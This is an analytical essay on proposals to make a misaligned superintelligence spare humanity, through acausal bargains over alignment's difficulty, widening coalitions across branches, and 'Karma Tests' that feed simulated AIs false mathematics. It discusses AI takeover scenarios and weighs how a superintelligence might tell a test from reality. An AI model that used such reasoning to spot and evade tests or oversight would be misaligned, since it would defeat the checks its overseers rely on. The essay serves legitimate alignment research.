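This condition might undo the bargain over alignment's difficulty. Learning that alignment was easy completely changes the apparent benefits, because it means the danger that motivated the promise never existed. A promise that covers this bargain would need an explicit term that such a discovery does not excuse breaking it.

However, the AI does not need to be sure that people will keep their word. One commenter suggested that a young AI, knowing as little as we do about future people, would put the chance at 50% and still want the deal. In the two-hypothesis example, that doubles the share a linear AI would require to about one part in 48 million. At a 1% chance, the share rises to one part in 950,000. Greenblatt thinks explicit commitments are unnecessary except under fairly narrow assumptions.

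Not everyone has to agree. Matolcsi estimates that enough people care about the survival of their friends and families to raise one part in 10 million of humanity's resources. If everyone now alive had an equal share of the universe, 800 people could supply this by giving up their entire shares, or 80,000 by giving up 1% each. This is about ten times what a linear AI would require in the even-odds case. It would fall slightly short if the AI's credence in hard alignment reached 91%, or if the AI put the chance of receiving the resources below about 10%.

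### Starting with nearby branches

In a 2025 exchange, Matolcsi agreed that trades across logical possibilities are eventually worth attempting but argued that they should come last. Parties that cannot communicate must first agree on whom to include. He suggested they look for a Schelling point, an option each would choose because it stands out and because each expects the others to choose it.

The first deal Matolcsi describes would be between the human groups and misaligned AIs that win in branches that split off after the AI race began, which he dates to the release of ChatGPT. Once these winners had learned to cooperate, they could make deals with the winners in branches that split off earlier. Later deals would include worlds where other empirical facts differ, and finally worlds where logical facts differ. Matolcsi says he took the idea of widening coalitions largely from a conversation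 with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher.

He gives two reasons for this order. The further away the potential partners are, the harder it is for everyone to settle on the same group and to guess or simulate what those partners want. He says he has no idea how to please beings who have power in a world where 2 + 2 = 5. Even the usual preference for simple hypotheses might not help, because those beings might give more weight to longer ones. He sees a decent chance that logical trades basically won't work.

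A world where alignment is easy may be much less strange than one where 2 + 2 = 5. People already have opinions about how a world with easy alignment would go, and it could contain people much like us who want much the same things. If so, a bargain over the difficulty of alignment could be among the first logical trades. But nobody can yet say how much else would have to differ for alignment to be easy, so we can't be sure its people would resemble us.

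Matolcsi's order also creates a timing problem. If alignment is hard, nearly all the winners in the first coalition are misaligned AIs, and they may not consider logical trades until long after they have taken over, by which time they may have killed everyone. The AIs would have to spare humans from the start, or at least record their brains, in case a later bargain made it worthwhile. *Even if we lose, we win* mentions brain scans as a possible fallback, with the AI later reviving people in the small share of the universe it gives to humans.

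If such coalitions matter a great deal, how an AI bargains could matter more than whether it is aligned. A commenter on Dai's 2019 post thought a misaligned superintelligence that "plays nice" in acausal bargaining would be better than an aligned one that doesn't. The commenter reasoned that the character of the whole bargaining community matters far more than how many of its members share our values.

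Whether that is right depends on what one values and on how much one AI can affect the community. Suppose misaligned AIs win every branch in both cases but always spare Earth. Humans then live in every branch but own almost nothing. Now suppose instead that aligned AIs never bargain, and that they win in as many branches as humanity survives in the two-hypothesis example. Humans then live in 47.5% of branches on average and own the same share of all resources. Someone who wants living humans in as many branches as possible would choose the first outcome, while a total utilitarian would almost certainly choose the second.

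Good behaviour by one AI may also achieve little if others exploit it. A commenter on *Even if we lose, we win* thought it quite possible that acausal trade is a "dog-eat-dog world", where superintelligences with better decision theories take advantage of civilisations with worse ones, perhaps by being the first to make commitments that others must accept. If so, making a misaligned AI better at bargaining might only help it get more from everyone else, including any surviving humans.

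## Simulated worlds in which mathematics appears different

If alignment is hard, a bargain over its difficulty is demanding for the AI, which must spare humans for the sake of a case it has proved impossible. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a forum post from April 2025, suggests making the AI doubt its proof instead. If powerful beings sometimes deceive simulated minds about mathematics, an AI with a proof cannot rule out that it is one of those minds.

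The post offers this as an answer to Soares's 2022 arguments against using simulations to win concessions from an AI. An AI that can prove humans almost never win has little reason to worry about simulations run by humans. According to the post, the AI loses this reassurance if the simulators can remove the evidence of their existence from mathematics.

Older proposals relied on an AI's doubts about whether its surroundings were real, rather than doubts about its mathematics. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) suggests convincing an AI that simulators will shut it down or penalise it for misbehaving. Without this threat, an AI with the goal of making humans happy might forcibly stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom had earlier described "anthropic capture", in which an AI with modest goals behaves in ways it expects possible simulators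 to reward.

### How a Karma Test works

In a *logical counterfactual simulation*, the inhabitants have false beliefs about some part of logic or mathematics. The simulators cannot make 2 + 2 equal 5, but they can edit the inhabitants' minds to stop them from thinking about certain parts of mathematics and make them believe in other parts that don't exist. They also edit what the inhabitants observe, so that every prediction based on the false mathematics seems to come true.

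The post is mainly concerned with changing *Kingmaker Logic*, its term for the part of mathematics and logic that determines which agents end up ruling the universe. If this logic makes aligning a superintelligent AI very hard, misaligned AIs will rule. If it allowed creatures with the minds of pigs to build a technological civilisation, pigs would rule, because creatures like humans would never evolve.

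A *Karma Test* then works as follows:

1. The simulators create a world with false Kingmaker Logic, in which a certain kind of agent seems bound to win.
2. That agent takes power and concludes that nobody could challenge it unless mathematics were very different.
3. The simulators watch how it treats weaker agents.
4. If it spares some resources for them, the simulators introduce themselves and give it resources in the real world. If it treats them harshly, the simulators are less generous. They avoid severe punishment, because they might be in a test themselves.

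In the author's example, a group of old women rule a simulated world through wizardry. Whenever they reason about the universe from first principles, the simulators edit their thoughts so that they seem to have a mathematical proof that magic should exist. If they decide to torture someone, the simulators take the victim out of the simulation and put an actor in their place. After a few years, the simulators bring the wizards into the real world and tell them that magic does not exist. Cruel wizards become ordinary citizens there, while those who showed a little more mercy control far more resources.

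The author also wants a few inhabitants to warn the rulers that they might be in a test. The warning would have no evidence behind it and might sound just like a victim's desperate plea. But every ruler would at least have considered the possibility before deciding what to do.

Nobody needs to run such tests soon. The author imagines people running them in the far future with the help of an aligned superintelligence. They would do so because humans value "divine justice" for its own sake and because the tests would give misaligned AIs some evidence that they might be in a test too. The author thinks that even discussing the tests and intending to run them would add a little to that evidence.

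### Why a proof would no longer settle the matter

Suppose a misaligned AI takes over the real Earth and proves that humans lose in almost every branch. An AI being tested in a simulation could have an equally convincing proof, and rechecking it would not help, because the simulators could edit the check too.

The invented numbers from the two-hypothesis example show how much doubt this could create. Suppose each surviving branch runs one simulation in which an AI wins and finds a convincing proof that alignment is hard. If alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and 95% of branches survive when it is easy, the easy case contributes 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 AIs with such a proof per branch, all of them simulated. The hard case contributes about 0.5, nearly all of them real. An AI that finds the proof and considers itself equally likely to be any of these AIs should think there is a 49%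 chance that it is simulated.

If sparing humanity means giving up 10^−8 of its resources, an AI with linear utility would do so for a reward of about 1.05 × 10^−8 of a universe. Humanity had to offer the same amount in the bargain without simulations, but the simulations appeal to more kinds of AI. An AI that follows causal decision theory has no reason to give up resources for a case it knows is false, but it does have a reason to give them up for a reward it thinks it has a 49% chance of receiving.

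Someone had already suggested that in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, an agent that computes "even" might be a copy whose calculation Omega has edited. The Karma Test applies this idea to a whole civilisation's mathematics.

The 49% depends on the AI's starting credence as well as on how it counts copies. If, before finding the proof, it had thought there was only a one-in-a-million chance that alignment was easy, it would now put the chance of being in a simulation at about one in a million. Bushnaq's objection still applies, since rival simulations run by victorious AIs would lower the figure further.

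### Changing only the AI's chances

When Matolcsi questioned whether an AI would know which weaker agents to help, the author described a more direct version. The simulators would change only the part of mathematics that determines how likely the AI is to take over, and would reward it specifically for sharing with humans. Even if the AI seemed to prove that humans lose 99.9999% of the time, it could never be sure that they had lost. The author had spent more time on this version than on Karma Tests but had not written a full post about it.

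Matolcsi had suggested something close to this in 2024. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he proposed interfering with a simulated AI's thinking so that it reaches a very low estimate of humanity's chances of solving alignment. A real AI that reached a low estimate could then not trust it. He also proposed simulating an Earth like ours in a much smaller universe. An AI on the real Earth would then suspect that it was in a simulation run from a vastly bigger universe, and that even a small share of that universe would be worth having.

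### How likely a test must be

Let *e* be the AI's probability of being in a test, *R* the reward for sparing humans, and *c* what it gives up by sparing them if its world is real. Both *R* and *c* are in units of the AI's own universe. If the AI's utility is linear in resources, sparing humans has higher expected utility when *eR* > (1 − *e*)*c*. When *e* is small, this is roughly *eR* > *c*.

The author suggests that the AI spend 0.0000001% of the universe on humans, so *c* = 10^−9. At the author's estimate of 10^22 stars, humans would get 10 trillion of them. If the reward is a second universe as large as the first (*R* = 1), the AI should spare humans when it thinks the chance of a test is above one in a billion.

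The table shows the smallest *e* that is enough for other values of *c* and *R*. The second row is about the loss from a one-year delay in colonising space, and the third is one reading of Habryka's "non-trivial fraction".

| What the AI gives up | Reward of a thousandth of a universe | Reward of one universe | Reward of a million universes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−9 | one in a million | one in a billion | one in 10^15 |
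| 10^−8 | one in 100,000 | one in 100 million | one in 10^14 |
| 1% | 91% | 1% | one in 100 million |

The author makes two different claims about *e*. The original post says that the "vast majority" of agents who believe they are about to decide the fate of the universe may be in a test. In the comments, the author calls this only a "very remote possibility" that a superintelligence cannot rule out. If *e* were 90% and the reward were one universe, an AI with linear utility should be willing to give up everything it has, so asking for a billionth would be far too modest. If *e* is tiny, a billionth may be all that humans can ask for. The second claim is much easier to defend, and the author uses it to answer critics.

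### When the reward has no limit

The post mentions a reward of a googolplex times more paperclips, where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. If rewards can be that large, any value of *e* above zero is enough for an AI with linear utility, since the simulators can always offer more than *c*/*e*. This resembles Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward. However little you trust the stranger, a large enough promise makes handing over the wallet look worthwhile. The author considers Karma Tests far more realistic than Pascal's mugging.

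But an AI that takes such remote possibilities seriously must also consider tests that reward the opposite behaviour. For example, a paperclip maximiser that had taken over its own universe might reward simulated AIs for turning every planet into paperclips and leaving none for humans. Let *e*₁ and *R*₁ be the probability and reward of tests that reward sparing humans, and *e*₂ and *R*₂ those of tests that reward not sparing them. When both probabilities are small, sparing humans is worthwhile only if *e*₁*R*₁ − *e*₂*R*₂ > *c*.

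Larger rewards then make the AI's choice less predictable. Suppose both kinds of test offer 10^20 universes and the AI assigns mercy tests a probability of 10^−12. If it thinks ruthlessness tests are 1% more likely than mercy tests, it expects to lose a million universes by sparing humans, and if it thinks they are 1% less likely, it expects to gain a million. Nobody knows how to estimate such probabilities to within 1%.

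The author gives a reason to expect *e*₁ to be larger: anyone who fears total defeat would want winners to be merciful. This supports an argument with moderate rewards better than one with a googolplex of paperclips, because a small error in the probabilities matters much less when the rewards are moderate.

The author also thinks the tests would influence most updateless AIs whose utility has an upper limit, such as one that maximizes the average density of paperclips across all worlds. For these AIs, a larger reward cannot make up for an arbitrarily small *e*. Suppose an AI's utility can never exceed 1, owning its own universe is worth 0.5, and giving up a billionth of that universe lowers its utility by 5 × 10^−10. No reward can add more than about 0.5, so *e* must be at least about one in a billion for giving up that billionth to be worthwhile.

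### Whether anyone would run the tests

One commenter on *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* argued that humans "doing random stuff" is little evidence of how common such tests are in the universe, and even less if humans run them to fool a superintelligence rather than because they believe in them. The commenter added that a normal powerful civilisation that has already solved alignment has no reason to run them.

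The author accepts that the evidence is weak but thinks very little is needed when only a billionth of the universe is at stake. The author adds that the world outside the simulation might have another conflict in which one side fears losing everything, much as humans fear losing to AI. That side could run Karma Tests on simulated beings so that its enemies would wonder whether they were in such a test.

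This explains why someone would want the tests to exist, but not why anyone would carry them out. After the conflict, the losing side usually cannot run simulations and the winning side is no longer in danger. Only a side that can simulate whole worlds before the conflict is decided has an ordinary motive to run the tests. Any other side must either keep a promise it made before the outcome was known or value divine justice enough to spend resources on it. Dai doubted that people could bind their successors to keep such a promise.

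### Whether a superintelligence could be fooled

The same commenter doubted that people would ever understand an AI's internal workings well enough to trick every part of a superintelligence's mind. The author gave three answers. The subjects would not have to be smarter than humans, as long as they believed that nobody in their universe was smarter than they were. An aligned superintelligence could fool lesser ones. And the false mathematics would not have to be very consistent, because the simulators could rewind a subject's thinking whenever it noticed a contradiction and edit out the discovery.

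The first answer is weaker than it looks, because if simulators can deceive only human-level minds, a real superintelligence can use its intelligence as evidence that it is not in a test. To prevent this, the simulators would have to make limited minds falsely believe that they were superintelligent. The real superintelligence would then have to doubt its own abilities as well as its proof.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) argues that we should ask which agents can be in a simulation that they cannot distinguish from reality. Such simulations are known to be possible for at least some AI agents, even ones that know people run such simulations. An AI that trades in financial markets, for example, may receive only data. But an AI that has taken over a planet and studied it for a century is much harder to deceive, and the simulators would have to understand it extremely well to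 edit its thoughts.

Matolcsi's plan requires less deception, because the AI only has to spare humans before it becomes clever enough to investigate. He thinks a young AI could hardly become confident that its world was real if simulators could control its senses and thoughts, and if the outside world might have different physics. Karma Tests should also be most likely to work during this early period, when the AI has a proof but has not had time to check how reliable its reasoning is.

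### Whom the simulators want spared

An AI that believes it is in a simulation still has to guess what the simulators want. The economist Robin Hanson argued that people who might be living in a simulation should, other things being equal, live more for today, be more entertaining and care less about others. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) cites this as a reason why believing it is in a simulation does not by itself make an AI kind, and proposes teaching AIs that their simulation exists for the development of humanity.

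Matolcsi asks why an AI in a Karma Test should help humans rather than octopuses or rocks. The simulators might be crystal people who don't want anyone in other universes to break rocks, or they might want the AI to create new beings instead of preserving existing ones. He thinks this problem affects every proposal of this kind but is much worse if the AI can no longer trust logic, because the simulators may have put even the idea of an "agent" in its mind.

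The author replied that the AI should be kind to all weaker agents, because the universe has room for them. If the AI divided 10 trillion stars equally among a billion kinds of agent, each kind would get 10,000. The author worried only that some agents might want humans to be miserable and outvote those who don't, but thought evolution made such agents unlikely.

Matolcsi agreed that there was room for humans and mosquitoes. But he said there isn't room for everyone if "agent" and "existing" can mean almost anything. With more than 10 trillion kinds of agents, each kind would get less than one star. Some demands also conflict no matter how many stars there are. For example, humans cannot live on Earth without breaking rocks. Beings in a world with different logic also need not have evolved, so the author's argument about evolution may not apply to them.

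The direct version reduces this problem by rewarding the AI specifically for sparing humans. Matolcsi thinks an AI in his own scheme could work out what to do much as it learned during training which answers would earn approval. He expects a successful humanity to be one of the most obvious candidates for running a simulation of Earth. He is less sure what people should do if they might be in a simulation themselves. His best guess is that simulators would want people to follow ordinary morality, and he tentatively concludes that the possibility should not change how people act.

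### Doubting one's own logic

An AI needs arithmetic to work out whether *eR* is greater than *c*. If it suspects that someone has edited its arithmetic, it has no obvious reason to trust the answer. Matolcsi described such an AI as being in "total Cartesian doubt", after Descartes, who imagined that a demon might deceive him even about adding two and three.

The author concedes that a mind has to use ordinary arithmetic to imagine a world where 2 + 2 = 5, so it cannot fully imagine one. The author is also unsure how a superintelligence would assign a probability to being in a test, since nothing could prove or disprove it. The author hopes the AI would give the possibility a little weight, enough to make sparing humans worthwhile.

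Total doubt may not matter much in practice. If all of an AI's reasoning is unreliable, it has no more reason to kill humans than to spare them, so it can ignore that case and act as if its reasoning mostly works. Partial doubt is familiar. A mathematician may be sure that 2 + 2 = 4 but unsure of her own 300-page proof, even though the proof is certain if every step is right. An AI could likewise trust simple arithmetic but see a one-in-a-million chance that its long proof about alignment is the result of tampering.

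This favours the direct version over worlds with wizards or ruling pigs, because the direct version requires the AI to doubt only one complicated conclusion. But the AI still needs a way to decide which conclusions to doubt. The methods for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematics do not provide one, since they treat whatever the reasoner has proved as certain. An AI that used these methods might assign zero probability to a mistake in its proof, and then no finite reward would influence it.

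### Ethical objections

The author wants to minimise suffering in the tests. Simulators might skip the calculations that involve suffering, use actors and guess the results afterwards. If the actors were unconvincing, the simulators could edit the subjects' minds to stop them noticing.

That would protect the victims but not the AI being tested. Matolcsi says this AI cannot be an actor, since the simulation is meant to find out how it behaves. He also says it may be conscious, so his rule that simulated people should end up glad to have existed covers the AI too. He was "somewhat conflicted" about tampering with an AI's estimate of humanity's chances, and thought the rest of his scheme could achieve a good deal without doing so. Karma Tests would involve much more tampering, since simulators might repeatedly delete the AI's discoveries.

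One commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* warned that fooling young superintelligences would probably provoke retaliation from mature ones. Matolcsi replied that he was offering deals that were good for the AI, and would not call this fooling it. Karma Tests would be harder to defend this way, because they depend on false beliefs.

Moral limits on the simulators can also weaken the incentive. Matolcsi notes that if simulators refuse to create AIs whose lives are constant misery, a miserable AI can conclude that its world is real and that it can safely kill everyone. If an AI expected any simulators who cared about humans to refuse to edit minds, it would also have less reason to doubt its proof. Some rewards would be unacceptable too, such as giving planets to an AI that wanted to fill them with suffering. Matolcsi would try to negotiate a harmless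 substitute but accepts that this may sometimes be impossible.

### Whether the scheme lowers logical risk

The author thinks logical counterfactual simulations have an advantage over payments between branches, from which a utilitarian gains nothing. The author adds that someone who wants as many copies of herself as possible to survive gains nothing either, because her surviving copies could duplicate themselves with fewer resources than they would need to buy back the doomed ones. *If one surviving civilization can rescue others*, a post from May 2025, estimates that very efficient computers could simulate 8 billion people on about 16,000 watts, similar to the power an electric car uses.

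According to the author, simulations that make mathematics appear different are also zero-sum if you add up all the logical possibilities. But the AI gains if alignment is easy and humanity gains if it is hard, which reduces logical risk.

In the two-hypothesis example, both statements are correct. At the lowest reward that an AI with linear utility would accept, humanity gives up 10^−8 of all resources if alignment is easy and receives 10^−8 if it is hard. Humanity's expected resources stay the same because the two cases are equally likely, but anyone with diminishing marginal utility is better off. Payments between branches have the same effect, but they help little if almost every branch is lost.

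The reduction in logical risk depends on whether AIs accept the argument, and whether they do may itself be close to a logical fact. If the argument has a flaw that any superintelligence would notice, AIs will reject it in nearly every branch. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard and, independently, a 10% chance that the argument would persuade the AIs that win. The chance of losing nearly every branch then falls only from 50% to 45%. If different kinds of AI responded differently, humans would be more likely to survive in at least some branches.

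### Whether a deceived mind is a logical counterfactual

Mathematics stays the same in these simulations. A logical counterfactual is about what would really follow if a mathematical fact were different, but the simulators can choose what appears to follow. They can make a world where magic is provable and people otherwise live much as we do, whether or not magic would really leave everything else the same.

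Simulators can choose how far a logical change spreads, but a theory of logical counterfactuals needs a rule for this. *How counterfactual are logical counterfactuals* illustrates the difficulty with an agent that considers betraying its partner in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If the agent's reasoning led to betrayal, perhaps only its exact copies would betray their partners too. Or perhaps every agent that reasons in a similar way would, including early human ancestors, who might then have died out and left a world without people.

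A deceived mind is therefore better described as having false beliefs about mathematics. This is enough for the incentive, because the AI only needs to think that it might be such a mind. One commenter on the Karma Tests post suggested that parts of the post could describe how Omega decides whether to pay in a counterfactual mugging about logic. Omega could put you in a simulation where an even digit appeared to be odd and watch what you did, instead of working out what you would do if the digit were odd. The author agreed with the comparison, but said there was no guarantee that either idea worked.

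The AI may still need a theory of logical counterfactuals to decide what to do. If its proof is wrong, alignment is easy in the real world, and the AI has to work out who would live in such a world and what they would reward, even though its own mathematics implies that no such world is possible. In the direct version, the AI can start by supposing that the simulators are much like the humans it sees. Matolcsi thought this could work, but was unsure whether it makes sense to talk about "humans" in a simulation where logic works differently.
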